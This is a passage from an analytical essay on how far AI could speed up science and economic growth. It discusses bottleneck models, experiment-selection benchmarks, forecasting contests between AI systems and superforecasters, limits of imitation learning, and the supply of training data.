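| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

Making machines 100 times as productive instead of 10 times makes progress only about a fifth faster in the top row, but ten times as fast in the bottom row. So superhuman ability is worth far more in a system that can do nearly every task than in one that can do a few. Jones calls a tenfold acceleration transformative, and on these assumptions machines must take over about half of the human tasks to achieve it, however productive they are.

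The ceiling of 225 for a 90% takeover assumes that laboratory equipment also becomes infinitely productive. If AI does half of the machine tasks and the rest of the equipment stays as it is, the ceiling falls to about 18. The figures are also very sensitive to θ. At θ = −½, the 2.25 rises to 3.4, but the 225 rises to 3,375.

Jones bases his choice of −1 on his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found θ below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one. They compared teams with different people, not laboratories with different machines, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI. Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This shows that greatly speeding up one task is not enough to speed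 up a whole field to the same degree, but it is weaker evidence about a system that greatly speeds up most tasks at once.

All these figures describe the initial jump in the rate of progress. As ideas get harder to find, growth slows again unless AI keeps improving or the research budget keeps rising. Jones also describes a "double bottleneck". The economy combines the products of many fields, so a few slow fields can hold back total growth even if research in the others advances quickly.

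A modest acceleration in growth could still matter a great deal if it lasted. American productivity has grown by about 1.8% a year since the Industrial Revolution. Growth 1.44 times as fast, or about 2.6% a year, would raise living standards about 47-fold over 150 years instead of 15-fold.

Jones also co-led Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which analysed 207,000 research sessions and modelled how much AI could speed up different fields. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that current AI could roughly double research output in computational fields and that future AI could raise it up to 16-fold, while laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that the 16-fold figure requires AI to do every non-physical step, and that the researchers present these figures as scenarios, not forecasts.

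### Intelligence saturation

A similar ceiling may apply to the whole economy. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide production into a physical part, P, and an intelligence part, I, which covers everything that someone could do remotely. A restaurant needs a cook as well as a recipe, and they know of no recipe that makes food dramatically more enjoyable. They combine the two parts with the earlier formula for a firm's output, but allow unequal weights:

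Y = (τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is output and τ is the weight on the physical part. If the weights are equal, ρ is −1 and everything starts at 1, then raising I to 10 lifts output to 1.82. No amount of intelligence can lift it past 2. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. It follows whenever ρ is below zero and the physical part stays fixed.

The height of the ceiling depends heavily on the parameter values. Kording and Marinescu's baseline uses a physical weight of 0.2 and an elasticity of substitution of 0.6, which makes ρ about −0.67. They also consider a case with ρ = 0.25, in which the two parts are substitutes. Their formula gives the following outputs, with P held at 1.

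| | I = 10 | I = 100 | Unlimited I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, ρ = −1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Physical weight 0.2, ρ = −0.67 | 4.4 | 8.7 | 11 |
| Physical weight 0.2, ρ = 0.25 | 6.9 | 56 | No limit |

An elevenfold rise in output would be far larger than most economists expect from AI, so AI could make a large difference even with saturation. Nobody has directly measured the elasticity or the weight. Kording and Marinescu take the elasticity from estimates for labour and capital in American factories, and choose the weight to illustrate a particular path for wages.

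Kording and Marinescu's historical evidence is mixed. Computers and communications technology added no more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth, even at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, although computing power was doubling roughly every two years. This is evidence against expecting output to keep pace with computing. But those computers could do only a narrow range of tasks, so the result fits the top row of Jones's table at least as well as it fits a general limit on intelligence. Kording and Marinescu also cite a Danish study in which workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time. The study measured how early chatbots helped people in existing jobs, and offices may take years to reorganise around better AI. Their other examples include the Swedish top earners and Terman's children, which are weak evidence for the reasons already given.

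### Ways around a bottleneck

Intelligence can raise the ceiling by making better use of the same physical inputs. A fuller version of Kording and Marinescu's formula multiplies P by a productivity term, which they fix at 1. If better factory layouts and chemical processes raised that term to 10, the ceiling in the equal-weights example would rise from 2 to 20. Bessemer's converter did something similar for iron. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter doubts anyone can be confident that there is no such way around Amodei's bottlenecks. This is a fair objection to a fixed ceiling, but it doesn't show how quickly anyone would find a way around them or how much it would help.

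AI can also ease some bottlenecks. Many clinical trials run late because they cannot recruit enough patients. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could help by searching health records for people who qualify. In a trial that spends 12 months recruiting and 24 months following patients, cutting recruitment to 3 months would shorten the trial from 36 months to 27, but 24 of them would still be follow-up.

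The most ambitious reply is that AI can build the missing inputs. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, compared with once every few decades now. The estimate uses American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The process is Hosu's chain of factories building factories, with a much shorter delay at each step.

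The ceiling rises in proportion to P, so saturation depends heavily on how fast physical inputs grow. If P doubled every year, the ceiling in the equal-weights example would rise from 2 to 2,048 in ten years. If P grew by 3.4% a year, as US capital did between 1987 and 2024, the ceiling would rise only to 2.8 in that time.

The argument for yearly doubling is weakest where it assumes that AI able to do mental work would soon have cheap and capable machinery for physical work. Kording and Marinescu report that the price of an industrial robot fell roughly 5% a year over the 30 years to 2025, from more than $100,000 to about $20,000. The price of a given AI task has been falling far faster. Cheap intelligence might speed up robotics, but the robot industry would have to change a great deal before factories could double every year.

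Growth models without a ceiling, such as Restrepo's, generally assume that machines can eventually do all the essential work. Substitution between physical and mental work then matters much less, because no human task remains to limit output, and economic growth depends on how fast machines and their materials grow. If people must still do some essential physical work, the ease of substitution, ρ, determines whether there is a ceiling and how high it is. Models with and without a ceiling therefore differ mainly in their assumptions about how much of the work machines can take over, how well plentiful thinking can replace what remains, and how fast physical inputs can grow. Machine autonomy matters even in less extreme models. In a RAND model covering 2025 to 2045, the economy grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster with autonomous AI agents than with AI that only assists people, provided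 that the agents are safe.

### Hypotheses waiting for tests

If experiments are the bottleneck in science, better thinking should produce ideas faster than laboratories can test them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 British and American scientists for *AI in Science* (2026) and found signs of this. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they spent on more research. They also reported a substantial need to check AI's output. Nearly half of them had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026).

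Extra ideas can be valuable even when they add to a backlog. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and one in ten is correct. If AI doubles the supply to twenty and the scientists choose at random, they still average one discovery a month, and the backlog grows by ten. If AI can rank the ideas well enough to put 80% of the correct ones in the top half, the same ten tests yield an average of 1.6 discoveries. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that once reasoning is abundant, the main problem is choosing what gets laboratory time. If so, more intelligence would still be valuable for making that choice.

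The survey measures scientists' impressions rather than counting discoveries. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) gives firmer evidence from a randomised trial. The researchers gave 400 social scientists access to Claude Code, a coding agent, and compared them with a control group. After six months, those with access had started 14% more projects but had not submitted or posted more papers. A bottleneck later in the research process could explain this, but so could the short follow-up, since a paper in these fields often takes years.

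Other inputs should limit the value of more intelligence least in fields where results are cheap to check. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* predicts that mathematics and theoretical computer science will speed up first, because software can verify a proof in a formal language at little cost. Checking a result in most of biology still requires lab work, such as growing cells.

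### Choosing better experiments

The best evidence that more intelligence can reduce the number of experiments needed comes from AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems, such as selecting training data. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours. The researchers also had 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, work on the problems under the same rules. They compared the models with the best expert attempt at each problem.

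Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert standard, so it would need about 17 hours of experiments to match a result that took the expert 40 hours. This estimate is rough because it is based on only eight problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent progress has therefore come more from getting good results with fewer experiments than from getting much better results.

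If the drug team could make a similar saving, its 50 weeks of experiments would shrink to about 22. With instant thinking, the project would then run 4.6 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. But TasteVal's problems suit this kind of saving unusually well, because scoring a solution usually takes less than ten minutes, while drug researchers rarely have a quick, reliable score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, an older model, Opus 5.0, became about half as efficient, although four problems are too few to rule out chance.

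Jaffe and Sherburn also tested directly whether more thinking can replace experiments. They made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments, and it became 1.38 times as efficient at a 53% higher total cost. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is consistent with no gain. The extra reasoning could still be worth its cost to a laboratory with expensive equipment.

In some ways, the models were weaker scientists than the experts. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for this variation. Jaffe and Sherburn found no invented components in the 540 AI solutions they classified, but the experts' solutions had none either, so these problems may not have required invention.

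An experiment can also be valuable because it reveals something nobody was looking for. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) tested AI scientists on a simulated system with three variables, whose true law had a narrow feature that early measurements could miss. The AI systems tended to fit a smooth curve and leave the gap in their measurements unexplored. But in all ten trials where Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 took enough measurements to expose the anomaly, it found the correct law. The paper recommends spreading the first experiments across wide unmeasured gaps. This would take more laboratory time at the start but might save a team from refining the wrong theory.

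## Which problems would greater intelligence not solve?

Some limits would remain even if a laboratory had every instrument it wanted and could run experiments instantly. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The best strategy is to guess heads on every toss, which in the long run is right 60% of the time. Statisticians call the remaining 40% irreducible error. A gambler who bets $1 on heads at even odds wins an average of 20 cents a toss. A superhuman AI could not improve on that average, so nobody would have a reason to pay extra for its guesses.

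Better information can sometimes reduce an error that looks irreducible. The statistician Persi Diaconis and his colleagues used a machine that tosses a coin so consistently that it always lands the same way up. Someone with a sensor that measured the speed and spin of an ordinary toss could probably predict the result more than 60% of the time. But no amount of thinking about past tosses would produce that gain, because it depends on the new measurement.

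### Chaos

In a chaotic system, even much better measurements extend a forecast only a little, because small errors grow quickly. Suppose the error in a temperature forecast doubles every day, and the forecast is useless once the error passes 3°C. If today's measurement is wrong by 0.1°C, the error reaches 3.2°C after five days. A thermometer a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast to 15 days, and one a million times as accurate to 25. Each thousandfold improvement adds only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

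A more intelligent forecaster could correct mistakes in a weather model, but even a perfect model would start from imperfect measurements. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* quotes Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist behind the "butterfly effect", who concluded that "precise, very-long-range forecasting would seem to be nonexistent".

Some features of a chaotic system are still predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. People can also control some things they can't predict. A city can build a flood barrier without knowing the date of the next flood. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, quotes the writer Carissa Véliz on a more sinister form of control, saying that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there.

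### Chollet's upper bound

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that intelligence has a limit. In 2019, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at unfamiliar tasks. In March 2026, he called it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", in posts that the economics writer Noah Smith quoted in an essay that summer. Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further improvement is marginal. He accepts that machines think faster and remember more, but says people can mostly get these advantages from tools.

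In a guessing game, even a superhuman player needs about 20 yes-or-no questions to find one number among a million, because each answer can at best halve the possibilities. A player who currently needs 25 questions could therefore save at most a fifth of them by playing perfectly.

Some bound of this kind must exist, since no mind can extract more information from data than the data contain. Whether people are close to it in most kinds of work is much less clear, and Chollet's ball analogy does not measure how close they are. Small improvements can also be worth a lot. Smith describes the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for chipmaking machines. If one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. A slightly rougher mirror would look just as smooth to the eye but would be far less valuable.

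### Chess and mathematics

After centuries of studying chess, people were still far from the limit of how well it can be played. The best programs are rated at least 700 points above the top human players, though the ratings come from separate lists. If the gap is real, a top human would be expected to score fewer than two points in 100 games under the standard rating formula. Alexander's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* also lists Go and protein folding as areas where AI has vastly surpassed people.

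Mathematics now looks similar. Smith reports that AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, and that Terence Tao, whom he calls the greatest living mathematician, used AI to help understand the solution. The Riemann hypothesis is weaker evidence of a human limit. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude posted a proof in November 2026 that also covers a more general version. But news of a separate proof of the general version, made without AI, came the same day.

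The rules of chess and mathematics already determine the answer, so there is no irreducible error like that in predicting a coin toss, but both have other limits. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can decide, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop, and greater intelligence would not change that.

### Expert forecasters against AI

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that chess is unusual. They think many important real-world tasks have high irreducible error and that people already perform near the limit. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

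Superforecasters, who have exceptional records at predicting world events, are the best people to test this against. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, July 2025) found that leading models beat the crowd on 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus but were still well behind superforecasters.

Metaculus also runs regular contests between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems, or "bots". It scores each yes-or-no question as

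score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. A negative score means that the professionals did better. The last column of the table converts each average score into the probability that the bots would have given an outcome if the professionals had given it 70%.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
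|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The last two gaps are small enough to be chance. In *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professionals and ten bots answered the same 99 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Narrowing it to one point either way would take about 1,300 questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so using more bots did not help. Many of the questions concern things like petrol prices and car deliveries, so the contests test more than geopolitical forecasting.

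ForecastBench, a separate test, gives a similar result. It uses "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics, and "market" questions from prediction websites. Harford reports that by October 2026 superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and standard language models just over 61. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported in July that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions.

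This comparison has a serious weakness: the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty but says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the scores, points out that half of the superforecasters' overall result comes from only 57 market questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions reward access to data more than judgement, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer.

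A score of 68.9 out of 100 may seem to leave plenty of room for improvement, but 100 would require certainty about every outcome. Before any adjustment for difficulty, the index is

100 × (1 − √average squared error)

where the error is the gap between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Someone who knew that the biased coin had a 60% chance of heads would have an average squared error of 0.24 and score just 51. Nobody knows the highest score that world events allow.

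According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), an AI also beat people to win the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in 2026. Alexander reports that in early July, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning that summer's cup. But each cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part.

### Is the human level the limit?

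Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not pull far ahead of the best people, and so far no fair comparison shows it clearly ahead of trained teams. But a tie doesn't show that people have reached the limit, because an AI that was still improving would also tie with them as it caught up. Alexander expects the next two years to settle whether AI stays level with the best people or pulls far ahead.

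Some evidence suggests that the limit on forecasting accuracy is higher than the level human experts reach. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI forecasters still make mistakes, such as misapplying probability and being too confident, and that they cannot read some web pages that people can. If systems with these flaws already match experts, fixing the flaws should make them more accurate. De Neufville is an experienced forecaster but works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems.

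People and AI also share some avoidable errors. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the million-dollar Millennium Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, that year. This miss proves little by itself, because events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen. But repeated errors in the same direction are a bias, which a better forecaster could correct.

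The most useful forecasts would be about what happens if a government or company changes its policy. AI was significantly worse at these conditional questions about a year ago, and experts who spoke to Alexander thought it was still behind top superforecasters. On ordinary questions, a system that only matched superforecasters would still save a lot of money. Alexander used one that took five minutes and cost $8, while a team of superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars.

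### Tacit knowledge and "cloud laws"

Smith accepts that people may already be near the limit of individual intelligence, but he still thinks machines could bring large gains. One benefit is that they can be copied many times, and he also expects them to combine knowledge that nobody has written down. Zeiss's skill at making mirrors, for example, consists of many small tricks. Each employee knows different ones, often without realizing it, so even former employees could not explain the whole process to a rival. Chinese refiners of rare earths, a group of metals that are hard to separate, have built up similar knowledge over four decades.

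Smith proposes that a competing refinery could record its workers' actions with smart glasses and gloves and put sensors throughout the plant. AI would look for patterns and suggest small changes, and the refinery would keep those that worked. His examples are good evidence that such knowledge is valuable and hard to copy, but he gives no example of a factory where AI has captured it.

Noise would also slow the process. Suppose a refinery could gain 0.5% from each of 100 tricks, which together would raise output by about 65%. If daily output varies by 2% for other reasons, the refinery would need to run about 128 days with a single trick and 128 days without it before the gain exceeded two standard errors. Sensors that cut the variation to 0.5% would reduce this to eight days each, and the refinery could test several tricks at once. So Smith's proposal is plausible, but much of the gain would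 come from better measurement.

He also suggests that machines could exploit "cloud laws", his term for regularities too complex for a person to grasp or explain. He uses the same idea to answer Chollet's claim that people with tools can match machines. People working together can share only what they can put into words or simple rules, whereas a single AI system can use a complicated pattern without explaining it to anyone.

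Language is Smith's best evidence. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules of human communication with little success, and then AI systems learned to write fluently without them. Protein folding also fits the idea, as does weather forecasting, at least over short periods. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind system published in 2023, learned from about four decades of past weather and beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of measures up to ten days ahead. It found patterns that the conventional model had missed, but chaos still limits how far ahead it can forecast.

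Smith hopes that economics and politics also follow cloud laws. The forecasting contests are mild evidence against this, because an AI that had found strong hidden regularities in politics should be well ahead of the professionals by now. One reason AI isn't well ahead may be that it has too few examples to learn from. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, learned from about 170,000 known protein structures. A country that votes every four years holds only 25 general elections in a century, and a hundred such countries would hold 2,500, with different parties, voters and issues each time. Even if elections follow a cloud law, there may be too few of them for any machine to learn it.

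## How far can training on human work take a system?

A shortage of examples is also one of Hosu's main reasons for doubting that anyone could build a superior machine. Hosu lists three ways to train and test one: on records of past work, in simulations, and through real-world trials. Past records can teach a system to detect cancer, because doctors can find out later who had it. They help much less with curing it, because they can't show whether a different treatment would have saved a patient who died. A simulation could try every treatment, but Hosu wrote in 2019 that a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars could simulate only a single gene for a few nanoseconds. Real trials use up money and materials, and Hosu doubts that anyone would pay for millions of failures to find one brilliant machine.

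Language models learn from text of every kind, so one training run can cover law, chemistry and cookery. Hosu underestimated how far past records could take AI, thinking they could train a system only for very limited tasks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training on text.

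### Learning by prediction

During this stage, called pretraining, a language model reads part of a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain the scoring:

error = −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 10% after the first three words, its error is 2.30, compared with 0.69 at a probability of 50%. Training adjusts the model to reduce its average error over trillions of tokens, and later stages teach it to use what it has learned.

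A perfect predictor of human text would imitate the people who wrote it, including their mistakes. If 70% of writers answer a question correctly, the best prediction gives the right answer a probability of 70%. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a performance "ceiling" set by the quality of the experts' examples.

 

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this limit. If every expert contributes equally, a system that copies the group exactly earns the group's average score, so it cannot beat the best member.

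But predicting text can be harder than writing it, as Yudkowsky has pointed out. A textbook author can multiply 101 by 103 and then print "10,403 = 101 × 103", but a model that predicts the numbers after the equals sign has to factor 10,403. Pretraining can therefore reward abilities that the writer never needed. It may not teach them, because such passages are rare and a model can reduce its average error more by learning common patterns.

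### Five judges

A more dependable way to outdo the teachers is to average out their separate mistakes. Suppose five judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

Together they are right about 84% of the time, and a panel of 101 such judges would almost never be wrong.

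Majority voting helps less when judges share errors. Suppose five judges have the same misconception about 20% of the questions and err independently on the rest. If each is right 70% of the time overall, the majority is right only 79% of the time, and adding more judges can't raise that above 80%. If each judge is right only 40% of the time and all their errors are independent, voting lowers accuracy, and the majority of five is right 32% of the time.

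A language model can produce the result of such a vote without anyone counting the judges' answers. Software usually picks an answer at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns, so a model that copied the judges perfectly would be right 70% of the time. Lowering a setting called the temperature makes the software choose the most probable answer nearly every time, and for this model that is the answer most judges would give.

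Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess, using a database of about a billion games from the website Lichess. They trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500, giving them only the moves and results, not the rules. At a low temperature, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at about 1500. A player with a 500-point advantage would expect to score about 95 points in 100 games. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, probably ones where a weak player might blunder but most would not.

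The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player is not like a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. Lichess gives newcomers a rating of 1500, so the experiment stopped far below expert play. The researchers say it offers no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond those of human experts.

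### Combining what people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this work by training a small language model on simulated experts' writings about fictional people and places. Each expert knew some of the facts and was wrong about others. In one test, each expert knew only 20% of the facts, but a model trained on the writings of 100 experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. The experts' wrong answers were spread over many alternatives, so the right answer was usually the most common.

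Voting fails when most people share a misconception, as they might about a point of law. A model can still learn the right answer if lawyers write more about law than everyone else does. Abreu and colleagues found that a model could answer accurately when each expert knew only a small part of the world, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

A model can also combine facts that no single person knows. Suppose one expert knows that Mara was born in Tolvin, and another knows who founded Tolvin. Neither can say who founded Mara's birthplace, but a model that has learned both facts may be able to. A model could likewise combine a chemist's result with a doctor's observation, whereas nobody has time to read both literatures in full. This seems to me the most valuable of these routes, though real discoveries seldom fit together as neatly as these two facts.

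Developers can also choose better examples. If the quality of a writer's drafts follows a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the writer's mean, or better than about 94% of that writer's drafts. A model trained only on such drafts could write that well every time, but someone first has to recognise which draft in each ten is best.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effect of better data by training small models with combinations of the public data sets and training methods released between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 data came from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had voted for. By 2025, developers were collecting pages from the whole web and using a program to predict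 which would improve a model. Patel and Han think such filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from both good and poor text.

### The supply paradox

If AI is best at learning skills that leave a lot of data, the skills it learns may already be common and cheap. In *Excuse me, but the industries AI is disrupting are not lucrative*, the writer and neuroscientist Hoel (2023) calls this the supply paradox. The internet holds millions of songs, essays and comments because so many people can produce them, and an AI that learns from them adds to the glut.

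Hoel discusses an investment firm's estimate that AI could make an image for $0.001, compared with at least $100 for a human designer. Illustrators don't earn much, so taking over their work would not bring in much either. At the lower price, buyers would have to buy 100,000 times as many images to spend as much as before. Law and medicine pay better, but Hoel expects licensing rules and the demand for human oversight to protect them. In programming, Hoel thought that AI was replacing Stack Overflow, an advice website, rather than programmers. Hoel adds that this pattern, in which AI takes over work that pays little, probably doesn't always hold.

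In *Disruption starts at the margins, but doesn't stop there*, Krishnan (2023) replies that demand changes when something gets cheaper. About a century ago, people spent almost twice as large a share of their income on food as they do now, and cheaper food left them money for other things. Krishnan also argues that what AI does well depends on the quality and variety of its data as well as the volume. The models of 2023 handled customer support well but wrote mediocre short stories. Krishnan expected AI to start with the easiest work and then move on to more valuable work.

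Developments in programming have since supported Krishnan's view. Public code is abundant because many programmers share their work, but programmers are still well paid because companies want a great deal of software. Willison dates a noticeable improvement in coding agents to November 2025. GitHub's rewrite in 2026 went far beyond the advice Hoel had in mind, though engineers still supervised it. Forecasting is another counterexample, since few people are superforecasters but AI systems now roughly match them at far lower cost.

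Some of the creative work that Hoel expected AI to disrupt has been harder to automate. Fable 5 fell short of professionals on most projects in the Remote Labor Index, which includes web design. The internet is full of finished designs, but they don't record how the designer interpreted the client's request or fixed the files, so even a field with plenty of finished work can have few records of the skill behind it.

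Hoel's argument about prices is stronger. When several companies can train on the same public data, competition pushes the price of the work towards the cost of compute, and buyers keep most of the benefit. Abundant data can therefore make a skill cheap once AI has learned it, even if people were well paid for it.

### 300 trillion tokens

In June 2024, the Epoch AI paper *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that about 300 trillion tokens of public human text are good enough for training, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for using the same text more than once. At about 0.8 words per token, 300 trillion tokens is 240 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 5.5 million years to read them all.

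The researchers gave an 80% chance that models would use the full stock sometime between 2026 and 2032. The date depends partly on how much text developers use for each parameter, the adjustable numbers inside a model. About 20 tokens per parameter gives the best performance for a fixed training compute budget. Developers often use many more, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run for customers. The table shows the researchers' dates and the largest model that developers could train on 300 trillion tokens at each ratio.

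| Tokens per parameter | Largest model | Full stock used by |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 trillion parameters | 2028 |
| 100 | 3 trillion parameters | 2027 |
| 2,000 | 150 billion parameters | 2025 |

Patel and Han report that the most advanced models now use up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount of text, which corresponds to the bottom row. If so, some developers may already have used most of the stock.

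Forecasts of this kind have been wrong before. In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. Other researchers later found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than books and scientific papers, which led the Epoch AI team to raise its estimate of the stock fivefold. Accounting for the reuse of text raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. Even after the text runs out, developers could train larger models on the same data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could improve models by as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would, before progress levelled off.

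Pretraining showed no sign of levelling off in 2026. OpenAI published the average prediction error of 13 models on its own computer code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, then by 0.156 a year from February 2026. This means that the probability a model typically gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the faster improvement mainly to two years of accumulated research and delayed increases in scale. If so, the faster rate may not last.

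The OpenAI figures may also understate any shortage of human text, because they measure only code. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues noted that AI-generated training data had reliably helped only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. Progress also comes from sources other than better prediction. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same prediction error, ability rose about half as fast as at the frontier of such models, so later training and other improvements must matter a great deal.

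### $400 an hour

Where the records do not exist, developers pay experts to create them. An expert might write a task, a model answer and a marking guide, or grade an AI system's attempts. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relays Bloomberg's reporting that recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights lawyers, $170 to condensed matter physicists and up to $120 to software engineers.

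Most of this work pays far less. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gives a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates in early December 2026, with typical pay between $35 and $150. Rates also vary between recruiters. For law, medicine and finance roles open to Americans, *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, reports a median of $300 an hour at one company and $24 at another. These advertised rates don't show how many hours anyone was paid for.

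If a lawyer spends four hours writing a task and its answer, and a colleague spends an hour checking them, the task costs $2,000 at $400 an hour. At that rate, 10,000 tasks cost $20 million. If the resulting system answers 100 million legal questions, the data add 20 cents to the cost of each. A developer may be willing to pay 200 times the $2 an hour in Hosu's essay because the lawyer's work can improve every copy of the system.

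Paying people to write could never replace the internet as a source of training data. If people write 500 words an hour for $50, a trillion tokens would cost $80 billion and amount to only 1/300 of the estimated stock of text. Developers therefore have to buy small amounts of data for the skills their systems lack.

The rarest skills are the hardest to buy because few people have them, and many of those people work on confidential projects or, like Zeiss's mirror makers, cannot fully explain what they do. In AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*, a recruiter offered $80 to $90 an hour for a mineral exploration geophysicist to design and review tests for AI. A developer that finds only two such people cannot average out their mistakes as it could with thousands of programmers.

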